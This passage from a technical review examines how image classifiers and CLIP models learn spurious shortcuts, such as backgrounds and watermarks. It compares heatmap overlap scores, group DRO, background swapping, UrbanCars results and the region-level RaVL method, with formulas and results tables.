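$$\text{IoU}(M_y,B)=\frac{\sum_{j,k}\min(M_{y,jk},B_{jk})}{\sum_{j,k}\max(M_{y,jk},B_{jk})}$$

where the sums run over all positions in the image. The final score, adjusted intersection-over-union (AIoU), compares the heatmap for the true class *y* with the best-fitting heatmap for any other class:

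$$\text{AIoU}=\frac{\text{IoU}(M_y,B)}{\text{IoU}(M_y,B)+\max_{y'\ne y}\text{IoU}(M_{y'},B)}$$

If the overlaps are 0.3 for the true class and 0.1 for the other, the score is 0.75. If both are 0.6, the score falls to 0.5, even though the true class's heatmap overlaps the bird more. The score therefore measures which class's heatmap is more concentrated on the bird, not how much of the evidence comes from the bird.

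The table gives results for the Waterbirds group with the worst accuracy, which was landbirds on water for ResNet-50 and waterbirds on land for ViT-L/14. "Plain fine-tuning" uses only CLIP's own loss.

| Method | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | AIoU, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ViT-L/14 | AIoU, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 44.9% | 0.479 | 34.0% | 0.551 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 77.1% | 0.128 | 89.7% | 0.697 |
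| ERM | 54.4% | 0.139 | 58.1% | 0.680 |
| Group DRO | 73.7% | 0.274 | 90.8% | 0.644 |
| New method, spurious language loss | 77.5% | 0.499 | 89.7% | 0.711 |
| New method, spurious image loss | 77.5% | 0.587 | 90.5% | 0.709 |

On ViT-L/14, group DRO had the best worst-group accuracy but the lowest overlap between heatmap and bird of any fine-tuned model. It was 32.7 points more accurate than ERM, but its heatmaps matched the bird slightly less well, as expected if the objection is right. However, ERM got 42% of these images wrong despite an overlap of 0.680, so a good heatmap does not guarantee good answers either. Plain fine-tuning came within about a point of group DRO here and beat it on the ResNet-50. But the researchers stopped training for every method at its best worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels.

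The ResNet-50 seems to give a clearer result. Group DRO's overlap was twice ERM's but well below that of the untouched model, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the spurious correlation persists in its heatmaps. The scores for the other groups make this harder to interpret. Under ERM, landbirds scored 0.139 on water and 0.187 on land, while waterbirds scored about 0.92 on both. The landbird and waterbird scores add up to roughly one, as one would expect if the "waterbird" heatmap covered the bird in every picture and the "landbird" heatmap fell elsewhere. A network could produce this pattern by relying on land backgrounds to recognise landbirds. It could also produce it by detecting features of waterbirds and defaulting to "landbird" when there were none, which is a valid way to solve a two-class task.

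The new method changes the pattern. With the spurious image loss, landbirds scored about 0.59 and waterbirds 0.71, so each class's heatmap fitted the bird better when that class was correct. Using all four extra losses together gave slightly higher worst-group accuracy, 78.2%, but an overlap of only 0.281, which shows that even variants of one method can have similar accuracy and very different overlap.

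In the baby pacifier experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the ResNet-50 version on two ImageNet classes, pacifiers and water bottles. Accuracy on pacifiers without a baby rose from 30.8% to 96.2% with both ERM and the new method. The overlap in that group was 0.454 for ERM and 0.645 for the new method, and in the published examples ERM's heatmaps still centred on the baby's face when there was one. A network that can use either the baby or the pacifier would classify all of these pictures correctly. Pictures of babies with water bottles would better test whether it still used the baby. The test set also has only 50 images per class.

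Can openers were harder. The untouched model had 75.0% accuracy in the worst group, Group DRO reached 76.0%, and every other method scored below 75.0%. All of them also lowered the overlap, from 0.464 to between 0.205 and 0.356. Yang and colleagues blame the variety of can openers, the shortage of examples, and the fact that metal openers look like metal cans.

### How far to trust a heatmap

Much of this evidence depends on heatmaps, and there is good reason to be cautious about them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They gave one class a spurious signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as reliant on the signal if adding it to images from other classes made the network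 assign more than 85% of those images to the class with the signal. In the comparison networks, the figure was less than 10%.

When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the heatmaps of networks that relied on the tag highlighted it. Across four heatmap methods, these heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag, where 1 means identical. Networks that did not rely on the tag scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On the dog photographs, reliant networks scored between 0.71 and 0.88 and the others between 0.73 and 0.81, so the heatmaps hardly distinguished the two groups. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

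The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier. Participants clearly rejected the faulty models only when they had been warned about possible spurious signals and saw explanations from a method that tests named concepts. Heatmaps did not lead to clear rejection, even with the warning.

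These results apply only indirectly to Yang and colleagues' experiments. Grad-CAM was not among the four heatmap methods tested, and Adebayo and colleagues found explanations most useful when the signal is visible and the user already suspects it, as with the backgrounds in Waterbirds. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also reaches more favorable conclusions about some methods, even for unknown signals. Still, the false alarms show that a highlighted background does not prove that a model uses it.

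*Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) found that heatmaps made from CLIP's raw predictions tend to highlight the background instead of the object. It traced this to the pooling step, which combines features from different parts of the image and shifts them to the wrong regions. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) addresses the same reversal by producing the maps differently. A low overlap score for CLIP could therefore come partly from the heatmap and not from the model's use of the background. Comparisons between methods on the same CLIP model are probably more reliable than the absolute scores.

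Accurate heatmaps might not predict how well a model will do on new data. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) used masks of the important regions to train models whose heatmaps agreed better with experts. The training helped when the test data differed from the training data, but the models with the best-corrected heatmaps did not consistently generalise best.

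Heatmaps are more useful for suggesting hypotheses to test. In the carton example, a heatmap for a ResNet-50 highlighted the watermark, and Li and colleagues confirmed that the watermark mattered by adding watermarks to other pictures.

### Swapping the background

Waterbirds allows the same kind of test because its images are composites. Alavi put each test bird on the other type of background and counted how often the prediction changed. One of the methods compared, PEEL, trains on images with randomly swapped backgrounds. All the networks are ResNet-50s without a text encoder.

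| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Predictions changed by a swap |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1% | 13.1% |
| JTT | 80.6% | 12.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 9.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.2% | 8.4% |
| PEEL | 94.0% | 1.5% |

Group DRO and deep feature reweighting made the background matter less, as predicted, but many answers still depended on it. JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 6.5 points but barely changed the effect of swapping the background. Deep feature reweighting and PEEL were within two points of each other in worst-group accuracy, yet swaps changed more than five times as many predictions with deep feature reweighting as with PEEL. Worst-group accuracy therefore leaves a model's use of the background partly undetermined, and this result doesn't rely on heatmaps.

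The size of the difference is less certain, because PEEL was trained on the same kind of swap used in the test. Alavi also did not tune the other methods and trained JTT's first model for only one epoch, far fewer than in JTT's original experiments.

### Several attributes at once

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars with two planted spurious attributes, rather than the one in Waterbirds. The task is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture shows a car on an urban or country background, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow to its right. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%. Each class has 4,000 training images, so the rarest group in each class has about ten.

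The next table shows average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, and how many points accuracy differs from that average for each kind of mismatch. "Domain-independent training" treats each combination of background and object as a separate domain.

| Method | Attributes labelled in training | Average | Only background mismatched | Only object mismatched | Both mismatched |
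|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
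| Domain-independent training | Both | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

With labels for only one attribute, group DRO reduced the gap for that attribute but more than doubled the gap for the other. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up. When both attributes were labelled, all three whole-image methods reduced every gap, but average accuracy fell. It fell most with subsampling, which left only about 80 training images.

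Methods that infer the groups from errors had the same problem. When JTT's first model trained for one epoch, the background gap shrank to 8.1 points and the object gap grew to 13.3. With two epochs, the background gap was 23.3 points and the object gap 5.3. Environment inference showed a similar reversal. This happens because ERM learns the two shortcuts at different times. On validation images where all three cues were independent, after one epoch its predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The first model's errors therefore mainly reveal whichever shortcut is dominant when its training stops.

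Alavi's simplified model offers an explanation in which the network need not rely more heavily on the second shortcut. Each feature has a strength *s*, and the network is right when the features that support the correct label outweigh those against it:

$$s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\text{matched}}s_j-\sum_{\text{mismatched}}s_j>0$$

Suppose the car has strength 1.5, the background 3 and the object 2. When only the object is mismatched, the total is 1.5 + 3 − 2 = 2.5, and the answer is right. Removing the background shortcut leaves 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the answer is wrong, because the matching background no longer offsets the mismatched object. When both are mismatched, removing the background raises the total from −3.5 to −0.5. In this model, removing a shortcut can harm particular groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy.

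The UrbanCars results fit this account. ERM lost 15.3 or 11.2 points when one cue was mismatched, depending on the cue, and 69.2 points when both were, which suggests that one matching cue was usually enough for a correct answer. Group DRO with background labels did worse than ERM when only the object was mismatched, but it raised accuracy from 28.4% to 39.5% when both cues were. Alavi found the same pattern after adding a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut. Training on swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%.

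Methods that alter or target parts of an image can have this problem too. When Li and colleagues changed the texture of ImageNet training images to discourage reliance on texture, the effect of the watermark on carton accuracy grew from 30 to 36 points. *MiMu* (2025), which works on individual pixels or text tokens, suggests that a single token may carry information from several shortcuts, which would make the shortcuts hard to separate.

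Changing the right parts of the image can still work well. Li and colleagues' own method trains on images whose background or object comes from the other class, with a separate last layer for each kind of change. It kept average accuracy at 96.7% and reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It needs no attribute labels, but the researchers had to know both shortcuts and have masks showing where the car and the object were.

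Edits have their clearest advantage when the rare groups are almost empty. Alavi added four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border, to 8,000 small pictures of cats and dogs, and made each agree with the label 95% of the time. The expected number of training images in which all four disagree with the label is 0.05, so a training set usually has no such images to reweight. Worst-group accuracy was 0.0% for ERM, 0.2% for JTT, 34.4% for group DRO and 43.6% for deep feature reweighting. Training on images with all four shortcuts randomised gave 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. But when Alavi added four more shortcuts and randomised only the original ones, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the new ones were misleading.

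## A controlled comparison of whole-image and region-level fine-tuning

Randomising a background or a border works only if the developer already knows the shortcut and can edit the images. Varma and colleagues designed RaVL (region-aware vision-language learning) for cases where the shortcut is unknown. RaVL looks for the parts of images that a fine-tuned CLIP has wrongly tied to a class, then fine-tunes the model again with a loss that treats those parts separately. They compared it with group DRO and other older methods, adapted to CLIP, on models with planted spurious correlations. This comparison is the most direct test available of their two objections, although it does not fully separate them.

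### How RaVL finds the feature

The first stage needs a validation set with class labels but no group labels.

1. Classify every validation image zero-shot with the fine-tuned model.
2. Cut each image into regions, which can be equal pieces such as quadrants or boxes from a network that proposes likely objects. Embed each region with the model's own image encoder and classify it zero-shot as well.
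3. Cluster the region embeddings by cosine distance. Ideally one cluster contains flowers, another butterflies and another leaves. The number of clusters is between two and five times the number of classes, and an automatic criterion chooses it.
4. Discard the clusters with a low influence score, and rank the others by performance gap.

The influence score measures how often a cluster's regions resemble the model's wrong answer. For a cluster *c* and a class *y*, let $E_c^y$ be the misclassified images of class *y* that contain a region from *c*. The score counts them only if the model is less accurate on class *y* when the cluster is present than when it is absent. In each image, RaVL finds the region $r_i^{\max}$ that scores highest for the class the model wrongly chose. The influence score is the share of images in which that region belongs to the cluster's regions $R_c$:

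$$H_c^y=\frac{1}{|E_c^y|}\sum_{i\in E_c^y}\mathbb{1}\big[r_i^{\max}\in R_c\big]$$

RaVL takes the highest value over all classes and drops any cluster below 0.25.

The performance gap compares accuracy with and without the feature. If $n_{\text{in}}^y$ images of class *y* contain the cluster and $n_{\text{out}}^y$ do not, and the model's accuracies on them are $p_{\text{in}}^y$ and $p_{\text{out}}^y$, then

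$$G_c^y=w_y\,(p_{\text{in}}^y-p_{\text{out}}^y),\qquad w_y=\frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}}^y,\,n_{\text{out}}^y)}{n_{\text{in}}^y+n_{\text{out}}^y}$$

The weight $w_y$ is 1 when half of the class's images contain the feature, and close to zero when almost all or almost none do. A large difference based on only a few images therefore contributes little. The cluster's final score is the sum of the absolute gaps over all classes.

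Take some invented results for a model that relies on flowers to recognise butterflies:

| Validation images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies with flowers | 40 | 90% |
| Butterflies without flowers | 60 | 50% |
| Birds with flowers | 30 | 40% |
| Birds without flowers | 70 | 80% |

For the flower cluster, the butterfly gap is 0.8 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.32 and the bird gap is 0.6 × (0.40 − 0.80) = −0.24, so their absolute values total 0.56. The model misclassifies 18 of the birds with flowers. If a flower is the most butterfly-like region in 15 of those pictures, the influence score is 15/18 = 0.83, and the cluster stays.

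Now suppose that 40 of the butterflies without flowers sit on leaves, that the model gets half of these right, and that no birds appear with leaves. Accuracy on the other 60 butterflies is 77%, so the leaf cluster has a gap of 0.8 × (0.50 − 0.77) = −0.21. Leaves seem to cause the errors, but the actual problem is that these pictures have no flowers. The influence score can correct this mistake: if a leaf is the most bird-like region in only four of the 20 misclassified pictures, the score is 0.20 and RaVL drops the cluster.

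### The region-aware loss

The second stage returns to the fine-tuning data, which contains only images and captions. RaVL cuts these images into regions and assigns each region to one of the clusters from the first stage. It treats regions in the top-ranked cluster as spurious. RaVL also searches each caption for the name of a class and uses that as the image's label.

Let σ(*r*, *y*) be the exponential of the similarity between region *r* and class name *y*, divided by the temperature. Let $R_i$ be the non-spurious regions of image *i*, and let $\sigma_m(R_i,y)$ be the highest value of σ among them. The first part of the loss is

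$$L_R^i=-\log\frac{\sigma_m(R_i,y_i)}{\sum_{y\in B}\sigma_m(R_i,y)+\sum_{r\in S}\max_{y\in B}\sigma(r,y)}$$

where *B* is the set of class labels in the batch and *S* contains all the spurious regions in the batch. The first sum makes the image's other regions match the right class name better than the wrong ones. The second pushes each spurious region away from whichever class name it resembles most. The maximum in $\sigma_m$ is there because a picture of a butterfly may also contain trees, which have no reason to resemble the word "butterfly". One matching region is enough.

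For example, suppose the butterfly's own region has a σ of 8 for "butterfly", the highest σ for "bird" is 2, and the only spurious region is a flower with a σ of 10 for "butterfly". The loss is −log(8/20) = 0.92. If training reduces the flower's highest σ to 1, the loss falls to −log(8/11) = 0.32.

The second stage depends on the first, as the same numbers show. If RaVL fails to mark the flower as spurious, the flower stays in $R_i$ and supplies the maximum. The loss is then only −log(10/12) = 0.18, so fine-tuning favors the shortcut it was meant to remove.

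The second part compares regions for a fixed class name:

$$L_A^i=-\log\frac{\sigma_m(R_i,y_i)}{\sigma_m(R_i,y_i)+\sum_{j:\,y_j\ne y_i}\sigma_m(R_j,y_i)+\sum_{r\in S}\sigma(r,y_i)}$$

It trains the model to match the word "butterfly" more closely to the butterfly region than to regions from pictures of other classes or to any spurious region. The full objective adds both region terms to CLIP's loss, with a weight of 0.8 on CLIP's loss and 0.2 on the region terms. These terms lengthened each training step by 0.15 seconds on average.

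### 654 models with planted correlations

Researchers usually do not know which shortcuts a model has learned, so Varma and colleagues planted known ones. Each test paired an image feature with a word. In pictures of handwritten digits or clothing, the feature was a red rectangle and the word was a class name such as "nine". In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions and labelled objects, the pair could be people and the word "couch". The researchers sampled fine-tuning data in which the feature and the word usually occurred together, and evaluation data in which they were unrelated. The captions for the digits and clothing named the class but not the rectangle, as real captions often omit the spurious attribute.

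They then fine-tuned CLIP models with ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 image encoders, keeping the text encoder frozen. They included a model only if it had learned the planted shortcut. For all three random seeds, its accuracy when the feature was present had to be at least about 10 points higher on images with the target label and at least about 10 points lower on images with some other label.

Of the 654 models that passed, 291 came from digits and clothing and 363 from COCO. Since a dataset had to pass with all three seeds, these models appear to represent 218 combinations of dataset and starting model. COCO accounts for 121 of those, out of a possible 1,040 (520 datasets with two encoders each). So in nearly 90% of the COCO cases, the planted correlation did not produce a consistent shortcut of the required size. Dropping these cases is reasonable, because no method can find a shortcut that a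 model has not learned. But the results apply only to models with a definite shortcut, which may be uncommon among fine-tuned CLIP models.

### Results for discovery

Varma and colleagues measured discovery by Precision@10, the share of the ten top-ranked regions that contain the planted feature. They gave every method the same regions: quadrants for the digit and clothing images, and COCO's hand-drawn boxes for the photographs. The columns include only models whose shortcut changed accuracy by more than the stated number of points. All scores are percentages.

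| Method | 10 points (654 models) | 20 points (369) | 30 points (234) | 40 points (168) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 21.2 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 12.5 |
| Domino | 17.1 | 15.0 | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| GEORGE | 19.3 | 15.9 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| Distilling Model Failures | 20.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Yang and colleagues' detection step | 20.0 | 25.3 | 32.1 | 42.0 |
| RaVL | 61.8 | 76.2 | 84.2 | 91.1 |

The paper's main result is a 191% improvement over the closest baseline, which is the random ranking because no earlier method beat it across all 654 models. For the strongest shortcuts, the closest baseline is the detection step from Yang and colleagues, and RaVL's score is a little over twice as high.

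Working with regions does not by itself explain the result, since Yang and colleagues' detection step also compares accuracy with and without a particular feature but scored 20.0%. In an ablation on COCO photographs with the ResNet-50 encoder, ranking clusters by the unweighted gap in accuracy scored 21.2%. Adding the weight $w_y$ raised this to 40.9%, and adding the influence score raised it to 46.0%. For the strongest shortcuts, the same three versions scored 55.0%, 66.7% and 83.3%. These results also show that RaVL found the feature less reliably in photographs than its overall average suggests.

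The three whole-image tools, GEORGE, Domino and Distilling Model Failures, look for groups of failing images, but here they received isolated regions. They were also poorly suited to the target, because a tool that gives high ranks to failures such as butterflies without flowers will return regions without flowers. This may be why Distilling Model Failures scored so far below random ranking when the shortcut was strong.

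A later experiment by much of the same team supports this reading. In *TRoVe*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2025) trained 101 models to predict which way a blue circle was moving in a sequence of images, and planted a red background, a red rectangle or a red circle in most sequences labelled "moving south". The three older tools searched for errors among whole sequences from another class. The planted feature caused these errors, so it appeared in the failing sequences. Random ranking scored between 14% and 21%, GEORGE about 45%, Domino between 49% and 63%, and Distilling Model Failures between 60% and 69%. The new method, which clusters whole frames rather than regions, scored at least 98%. So the older tools can find a planted feature when the failing examples contain it. Their near-random scores in the RaVL experiment show that they transfer poorly to isolated regions, not that they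 cannot detect spurious correlations in vision-language models.

Varma and colleagues also ran RaVL on 12 public models without planted shortcuts, using automatically proposed regions. CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder recognised fast food restaurants 48.2 points more often when the picture contained a shop sign with text. A medical version of CLIP recognised an enlarged heart 15.3 points more often when the X-ray showed metal clips from the patient's clothing. The clips are clearly irrelevant to the diagnosis, but it is less clear that a sign is irrelevant to identifying a restaurant, and the chairs that helped a model recognise restaurant patios are even harder to call spurious. A person therefore has to decide whether the reliance that RaVL measures is legitimate.

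### Group DRO adapted to CLIP

To compare methods for removing the shortcut, Varma and colleagues had to give group DRO what fine-tuning data lack, namely groups and a separate loss for each example. RaVL's first stage supplied the groups. An image's class came from its caption, and its spurious attribute was whether it contained a region from the top-ranked cluster. For the loss, the researchers classified each image zero-shot against the class names and applied group DRO to those scores:

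$$L=0.8\,L_{\text{CLIP}}+0.2\,L_{\text{group DRO}}$$

This avoids a problem with CLIP's own loss, which for one pair depends on the other pairs in the batch. It also brings back a fixed list of classes, with two to five in the COCO tests.

The other methods in the comparison were:

- standard fine-tuning with CLIP's loss
- upsampling, which uses the same loss but draws images from rare groups more often
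- adapted ERM, which adds an ordinary classification loss to CLIP's loss
- the method from Yang and colleagues, with CLIP's loss and two contrastive image losses.

Adapted ERM and adapted group DRO both sample rare groups more often, so adapted ERM differs from standard ERM. The comparison's version of Yang and colleagues' method omits the language losses because the text encoder was frozen, so it lacks the part that expresses the spurious attribute in words.

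### Results for worst-group accuracy

The researchers report these results only for COCO settings where discovery had worked. RaVL's Precision@10 was above 60% in 192 of the 363 COCO settings and above 80% in 106. The researchers classified both whole images and separate regions, and computed worst-group accuracy for each. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Image average (192 settings) | Image worst group (192) | Image worst group (106) | Region worst group (192) | Region worst group (106) |
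|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 64.0 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 46.9 | 47.4 |
| Upsampling | 66.6 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 52.2 | 52.8 |
| Adapted ERM | 68.8 | 32.2 | 30.9 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| Adapted group DRO | 69.1 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, image losses only | 69.8 | 33.6 | 30.7 | 50.6 | 50.5 |
| RaVL | 69.8 | 39.1 | 40.8 | 57.8 | 58.5 |

The 8.2% improvement in worst-group accuracy reported in the abstract is relative. It comes from the 106 settings where discovery worked best, in which RaVL scored 40.8% and upsampling 37.7%, a difference of 3.1 points. Across all 192 settings, the difference is 1.3 points. Models fine-tuned with RaVL also still misclassify about 60% of images in the worst group, in tasks with at most five classes.

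The choice of encoder makes a considerable difference. In the 192 settings, worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | Images, ResNet-50 | Images, ResNet-101 | Regions, ResNet-50 | Regions, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 35.8 | 28.9 | 50.1 | 45.0 |
| Upsampling | 36.7 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 52.8 |
| Adapted ERM | 30.0 | 33.5 | 45.2 | 53.4 |
| Adapted group DRO | 31.6 | 34.9 | 45.8 | 53.1 |
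| Yang and colleagues, image losses only | 31.6 | 34.8 | 45.2 | 53.9 |
| RaVL | 36.9 | 40.4 | 55.4 | 59.2 |

With the ResNet-50, RaVL and upsampling perform nearly equally on whole images, and adapted group DRO does worse than standard fine-tuning. The paper reports no error margins for these averages, so a 0.2-point difference is not meaningful and a two-point difference is uncertain.

With the ResNet-50, RaVL's lead over upsampling was larger when the shortcut was strong. Among the 106 settings, the lead was 0.6 points overall, but 7.6 points where the original model's shortcut exceeded 20 points. With the ResNet-101, the lead was between 3 and 5 points at every strength. A consistent lead across subsets is better evidence than any single average, although the subsets overlap.

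RaVL's advantage is clearest in region-level accuracy, where it led the next best method by 5.6 points across the 192 settings and by more than 4 points with each encoder. Models fine-tuned with RaVL more reliably recognise a couch or a person shown alone, as one would expect if they had separated the two. But this measure favours RaVL, because only its loss trains directly on region embeddings.

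### Why group DRO did badly

Adapted group DRO and upsampling used the same groups, and both sampled rare groups more often. They differ mainly in the added classification loss, which raised average accuracy by 2.5 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points. Adapted ERM shows the same pattern. The extra loss seems to have improved accuracy on the common groups while reducing it on the rare ones.

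Overfitting is a plausible cause, because group DRO depended heavily on regularisation in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Varma and colleagues trained for up to 100 epochs with early stopping. They list no strong ℓ2 penalty, no adjustment for group size and no separate tuning of the weight on the group DRO loss. Errors in the groups could also have contributed, since a region wrongly assigned to the top cluster puts its image in the wrong group. But upsampling had to use the same groups and still gained 6.4 points over standard fine-tuning.

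Neither cause has much to do with text. Group DRO did well on the larger CLIP model in Yang and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, where it had the true group labels, so having two encoders does not by itself prevent the method from working. The RaVL experiment supports a narrower form of the single-modality objection, that the method's usual inputs are missing in this setting and a straightforward substitute did not work well.

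The measured benefit of region-level fine-tuning depends on which whole-image method it is compared with. RaVL beat adapted ERM by 6.9 points and upsampling, the strongest whole-image method in the table, by 1.3 points. Adapted ERM, like RaVL, adds a loss on class names to CLIP's loss, with the same weight, so that comparison comes closer to changing only the unit of training. However, the extra loss had made the adapted ERM baseline worse. Upsampling is what a developer would choose if region-level training were unavailable, but it relied on RaVL's region-level discovery to identify the rare groups. Every method that beat standard fine-tuning therefore used region-level information.

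No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison. It also covers only ResNet encoders, while most recent work uses CLIP models with transformers, which divide an image into small square patches.

### Later region-level methods for CLIP

Work since 2025 has mostly tried to remove the misleading region when the model is in use, without any fine-tuning. Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, first locate the object that defines the class, such as the bird, with a detector and a segmentation model. They then alter the rest of the image slightly until its embedding is equally similar to every class prompt, and put the bird back. If *z* is the embedding of the altered surroundings and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the embeddings of two prompts, the alteration minimises

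$$\sum_{a<b}\big[\cos(z,u_a)-\cos(z,u_b)\big]^2$$

With a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14), this method raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 71.6% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.6% on CelebA. With two smaller encoders, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about 10 points but lowered average accuracy by 5 and 8 points. It needs no group labels, but someone has to specify which part of the image matters. With ViT-L/14, contrastive adapters, which are small networks trained on top of CLIP with labelled data, reached 86.9% on Waterbirds and 84.6% on CelebA, so the older approach of training with labels still has higher worst-group accuracy, especially on Waterbirds.

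Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how the method treats the background. On Waterbirds, CLIP reached 56.5% when shown only the bird. Filling the background with noise gave 33.9%, which is lower than the accuracy on untouched images. An empty or noisy background is unusual input for CLIP and may favour one of the classes.

Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, tested a blunter form of masking on eight datasets. They split each image into foreground and background by clustering CLIP's patch embeddings, blanked out the background, and processed only half of the patches. Worst-group accuracies, in percent:

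| Dataset | Full image | Background masked |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.8 | 67.3 |
| UrbanCars | 22.8 | 40.3 |
| CelebA | 79.6 | 64.7 |
| MetaShifts | 86.7 | 52.2 |
| ImageNet-9 | 87.5 | 26.3 |
| Oxford Pets | 52.6 | 0.0 |

On the first three datasets, masking without dropping any patches gave almost the same results, so the results came from the masking. Masking helps when the spurious attribute fills a separate background, as in Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In CelebA, the signs of gender are in the face, next to the hair, so removing the background leaves them in place. Wu and Cai improved results on CelebA because they used a tool that separates hair from face. A region-level method has to draw the boundary in the right place, which requires some idea of the shortcut or the core feature. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise found that removing backgrounds improved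 CLIP's accuracy but picking the right foreground from many candidates remained difficult.

Text does not reliably help with that choice. On Waterbirds, Zawish and Davy found that background patches are closer to the prompt "a photo of a bird" than the patches showing the bird. When they kept the half of the patches that best matched the prompt, worst-group accuracy fell from 50.8% to 18.5%. They propose averaging the difference in similarity between background and foreground over a dataset, and masking only if the average is positive. Its sign correctly predicted whether masking would help on seven of the eight datasets, though one of the seven was a tie, with zero accuracy both with and without masking. On the eighth, MetaShifts, the prediction was wrong for all six CLIP models they tried.

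*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) uses regions to check how often the background causes CLIP's errors. The method clusters an image's patches, blocks CLIP from using one cluster at a time, and records how much the image's similarity to a caption falls. Unlike a gradient heatmap, this tests the effect of removing a region. The paper applies the method to CounterAnimals, a benchmark that divides animal photographs into an easy and a hard set meant to differ in how typical the background is. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the background drove only 6% to 7% of the errors in each. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. A drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds is therefore weak evidence of a background shortcut.

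In the same paper, CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points when an image editor placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 new settings. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Editing faults may explain part of the loss, but the variation suggests that developers should check each class for shortcuts.

### Shortcuts without a location

Varma and colleagues say that RaVL cannot handle features such as brightness or gender, which do not belong to one region. Gender in CelebA is a borderline case, since separating hair from face was successful. Other signals, such as the traces that cameras and image compression leave in a picture, are spread over every pixel. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied these traces in *Invisible Shortcuts*. Photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so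 the trace of the lens correlates with the subject.

To see whether models use this, they trained networks with CLIP's loss on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, in which the association between camera settings and topics was weak, natural and strong respectively. The stronger the association, the more the camera traces interfered with recognising what was in the picture, and the worse the network recognised ordinary images. No box or mask can isolate such a trace. Randomly altering whole training images, by blurring them, changing their colours and converting some to greyscale, made a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet less sensitive to the traces. Training against one kind of trace also reduced sensitivity to others, whereas Li and colleagues found the opposite with backgrounds and watermarks.

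Another way to look for features that can't be outlined in an image is to use captions. *SPELUNKA* (2026) captions images automatically and uses a language model to derive candidate spurious correlations from the captions, without group labels or fine-tuning. This method could identify a property of the whole scene if the captions mention it, but it would miss lens artifacts that they don't describe.

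## Missing labels and the role of text in contrastive models

Group DRO needs a class label, a group label and a separate loss for every training example, and deep feature reweighting needs a last layer to refit. A contrastive model fine-tuned on captions has only a rough substitute for each. The strength of Varma and colleagues' second objection, that earlier methods assume a single modality, depends largely on how good these substitutes are.

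### Substitutes for the missing inputs

Captions often name the class, so a developer can search them for class names, as Varma and colleagues did. But a search for "butterfly" misses a caption that says only "monarch", and a search for "collapsed lung" wrongly matches an X-ray report that says "no collapsed lung".

Group labels are harder to recover because captions tend to leave out the spurious attribute. CLIP can supply these labels if the developer writes a prompt for each value of the attribute, such as a bird in a forest and a bird on water, and classifies the training images with those prompts. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested such labels in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*. In the group where the labels were least accurate, those from the ViT-L/14 encoder were right for 72.0% of images on Waterbirds and 97.1% on CelebA. Clustering the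 image features gave 17.9% and 62.4%, and treating a trained model's errors as the minority group, much as JTT does, gave 16.1% and 16.5%. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) likewise found that large pretrained models are quite accurate at predicting the spurious feature. Text can therefore replace much of the annotation work, but only for an attribute that somebody already suspects of being spurious.

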